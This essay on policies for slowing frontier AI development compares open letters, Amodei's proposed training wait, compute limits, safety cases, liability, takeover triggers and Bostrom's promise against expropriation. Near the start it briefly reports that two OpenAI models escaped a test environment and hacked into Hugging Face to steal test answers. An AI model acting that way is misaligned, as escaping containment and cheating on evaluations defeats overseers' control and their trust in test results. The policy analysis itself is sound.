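In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster AI, later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

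The signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their reasoning fits the test that a slowdown must bind everyone. Nolan reports that no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the developers want a neutral party to verify that all of them are slowing at once.

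The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety accord that five developers and Nvidia signed in September, provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speed as before. Suppose the audits led every developer to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%. In the model, developers respond to the lower danger by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and the best common limit on capability research, it would fall to 4%. The accord allows for the audits to become law later, but a law that copied its text would still let each developer choose its speed.

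On November 30, Amodei proposed legislation that would affect the speed of AI development directly (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this wait and postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

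By Gan's equations, if every developer had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each gain in capability for research, the takeoff would last about 20.6 to 21.5 months instead of 18. Five to seven weeks of that delay would come in the second half of the capability range, where a 10% cut in compute would add only two days. Even a 14-day wait, if everyone adopted it, would add about three weeks overall. These figures are probably too high, because the model applies the wait to every small gain, whereas Amodei would apply it only to much stronger models.

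Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. They had dipped below their initial price the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence. But the rise suggests that a developer can accept a speed limit without frightening its shareholders the way a state takeover would.

Outside the companies, many objections concern who would write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race for customers and investors is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed slowing it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cold reception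 outside Anthropic. The complaint has some force, since a rule that delays everyone equally keeps the leader in front, but that is no reason to think the rule would fail to reduce danger.

### Limits, safety cases, lawsuits and shared winnings

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or release. The table compares required safety cases with the other measures.

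| Measure | Binds all developers? | Spares safety work? | Acts when risk is highest? | Can a government adjust or lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of takeover | No, mainly American firms that need investors | No | No, mostly years earlier | Hardly |
| Limit on compute or capability | At home; abroad only by agreement | Yes, if safety research is exempt | If it tightens as models improve | Yes |
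| Required safety cases | At home; abroad only by agreement | Yes, developers need the research to pass | Yes, if assessors can judge the risk | Yes, model by model |
| Liability for harm | Firms with assets that courts can reach | Yes, for harms a firm could pay for | Only up to what the firm is worth | Slowly |
| Agreed sharing of winnings | Only those that sign | Mostly | Throughout the race | Only if the signatories agree |

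Limits on compute are the easiest to check, because large data centers are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which developers must use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's equations, holding every developer to 5% would lengthen the takeoff to 33 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 40%, even without the extra safety research. If a government feared foreign rivals and allowed a delay of at most 12 months, the best single limit for all developers would still lower the probability of catastrophe to 47%.

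However, a regulator would have to check how developers label their compute, because some might count capability research as safety research. A fixed percentage also adds most of its time early in the takeoff, so the requirement would have to tighten later to do well on timing.

Safety cases adapt to the danger automatically, since a more dangerous model needs stronger evidence. Amodei had already called in June for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). But assessors would have the difficult task of estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In Gan's comparison, a limit on compute sets the length of the delay but leaves the risk uncertain, and a cap on risk does the reverse. A government can guarantee both his monthly cap on risk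 and a delay of at most 12 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes.

Gan also finds a way to keep both promises with a fairly small loss to customers. The developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed. Because compute quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can match the research speed it would have had a year earlier with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Under one such plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8% even at the lowest safety productivity with which the plan works, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. An investor panic wouldn't produce this sequence, because a developer short of chips can't put them all into safety research.

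Liability would make developers pay for accidents, so it would encourage safety work instead of reducing it. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss from liability is only $1 billion. If they also expect the state to take half the company, that loss falls to $500 million, so the threat of a takeover can make liability less effective.

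Agreements to share profits would reduce the reward for coming first, and in Tan's model they do so more effectively than confiscation. The money also stays with companies that could spend it on safety. Gan studies a more radical form of sharing, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and developers slow to the pace they would choose together. But foreign rivals could read the findings too, and a developer that published a few months late would regain a lead. Competitors that agreed to share profits might also break antitrust law. Gan notes that even the White House accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

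### Staying just below the trigger

A takeover trigger is a level of capability or size that sets off state control. The Sanders bill has size triggers, and a government worried about dangerous models might prefer capability triggers. Either kind gives developers a reason to stop just short of the trigger level.

French employers respond this way to labor law. Many rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that the rules cost an affected firm about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. They also estimated that the economy loses 3.4% of national output because some productive firms stay small and French wages don't fall enough to offset the extra cost.

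A takeover without compensation would cost owners far more than 2.3% of their wage bill. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion just below the trigger, and a stronger model would raise that to $150 billion but bring a 50% chance of a takeover. The company's expected value with the stronger model is $75 billion, so the owners stop. They would build it only if it more than doubled the company's value.

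If the threshold for a takeover marks the point where models become dangerous, supporters of slower AI would want developers to stop there. But developers would adapt to whatever officials measure. If officials limit training compute, a company can use better algorithms or let a finished model spend more time on each problem. If they limit a test score, it can improve skills the test doesn't measure. Several developers might also stop just below the threshold, ready to cross it as soon as a new government seemed less likely to act.

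With a takeover trigger, owners can lose everything over a small gain in capability. Requirements that tighten in smaller steps would reduce the incentive to stop just short of the trigger. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that a state-run project require staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop. She also suggests reports at regular intervals and after each large increase in compute, since one test may reveal a danger that another missed. Private developers could report in the same way.

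### Hiding what models can do

Developers can also cross a trigger secretly. They often use their newest models internally before selling them, so officials and rivals may not see a capability until months after it exists. Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag to their model of two firms that can either race or keep to a safe pace, which lets one firm speed up without the other noticing until the lag ends. If safety improves at half the top speed of development and the lag is six months, a cheating firm gains a lead of three months' full-speed work before its rival can respond.

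The effect of the lag depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, the firms race even with a very short lag. If it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace however long the lag is. At intermediate levels of danger, they can keep to it only if the lag is below a certain length, because a longer lag makes cheating more profitable.

Fudenberg and Koh study secrecy between rivals, not secrecy toward the state. But a capability trigger would probably increase both, since a developer hiding a model from officials can't easily show it to competitors. The lag would then grow, and voluntary restraint would be harder to sustain. A developer might also avoid testing its models thoroughly, so that it has no dangerous abilities to report.

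One suggested remedy is to let outsiders, such as the testing group METR, follow research inside the company. Amodei's plan would require evaluators of this kind. Developers would be more willing to cooperate if they lost less by answering honestly. In Gan's example, a developer that waits three months loses about 8% of its expected value if its rivals don't wait, and less than 1% if they do. The developer's owners would lose all of it in a takeover without compensation.

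### Bostrom's case for promising not to expropriate

Bostrom recommends nearly the opposite of a deliberate threat. He thinks governments should commit not to nationalize a developer, impose special punitive taxes on it or force its foreign shareholders to sell. Such a promise would attract investment, and it could also give foreign governments and wealthy people abroad a stake in the leading company, which might make them less eager to race against it or sabotage it.

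He also worries about who would control a nationalized project. An American one would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership, and a secretive security agency might run it. A private company and a government can each check the other's power. Property law also already exists, whereas a new institution might take years to set up. Under his plan, the government could still ban unsafe products and halt development of stronger models until they met its safety standards.

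Because leaders can break promises, Bostrom suggests several ways to make this one more credible. Politicians could repeat it in public, pass it into law and write it into treaties. A more unusual option is to have data centers run only while enough foreign countries send them signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries withholding their messages to shut the data centers down if the United States seized the company. This mechanism might also help enforce an agreed pause, but it would let foreign governments pressure the United States over unrelated disputes.

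The best reply to Bostrom is that his promise removes a grievance but also speeds up AI, because investors who no longer fear expropriation will fund more chips. If governments then fail to pass safety rules, nothing will replace the lost delay. Wide share ownership could make those rules harder to pass. A law that halts training for a year would hurt shareholders, so the many influential owners whom Bostrom counts on to oppose a seizure might oppose that law too.

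The threat of takeover seems to slow AI too little to be worth keeping for that reason alone. In 2026, the fear of a takeover probably cut investment by less than 5%, and in Gan's racing model the risk of one also makes developers hurry. The threat may be more useful in negotiations. A developer that fears losing its company has a reason to accept limits on its speed that it would otherwise fight, so a government could offer Bostrom's promise in return for binding safety rules. If the government made the promise first, it would have less to bargain with.

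### Could a government reshape the threat?

The state could promise that after any takeover it would repay safety and security spending in full, with interest, even if owners lose everything else. The earlier $10 million safety project was worth only $5.5 million to a developer facing a 15% yearly risk of takeover without compensation. A refund with 10% interest would add about $5.6 million, bringing the total to $11.1 million, so the company would go ahead. Without interest, the total would be about $9.9 million, slightly less than the project's cost.

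The refund would most help long-term safety research, which the threat damages most. But companies would try to label as much spending as possible as safety, and auditors would have to decide whether to count projects that make a model both more reliable and more capable. Investors would also have to trust the government to honor the refund while it was taking the rest of their property. Even if they did, the refund would not affect foreign developers or improve the timing of the slowdown.

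A bigger change would be to threaten only developers that break a speed limit. Developers that obeyed the limit would have little to fear, so investors would not have to hold back. In Gan's example, a developer expects to have $200 billion at the end of the race, and a month's head start is worth about $5.5 billion. If the developer would lose the whole company for cheating, a 3% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it. If the penalty were a $10 billion fine, the chance of getting caught would have to be more than 50%.

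Owners might doubt that a government would seize a trillion-dollar company over one month of forbidden training. The Takings Clause could also require compensation, which would soften the threat to shareholders, although executives would still lose their jobs. A government could more easily impose a fine that grew with each day of violation, or cut off the company's supply of new chips. Either penalty would discourage companies from breaking a speed limit on AI development, and the state wouldn't have to run an AI company.
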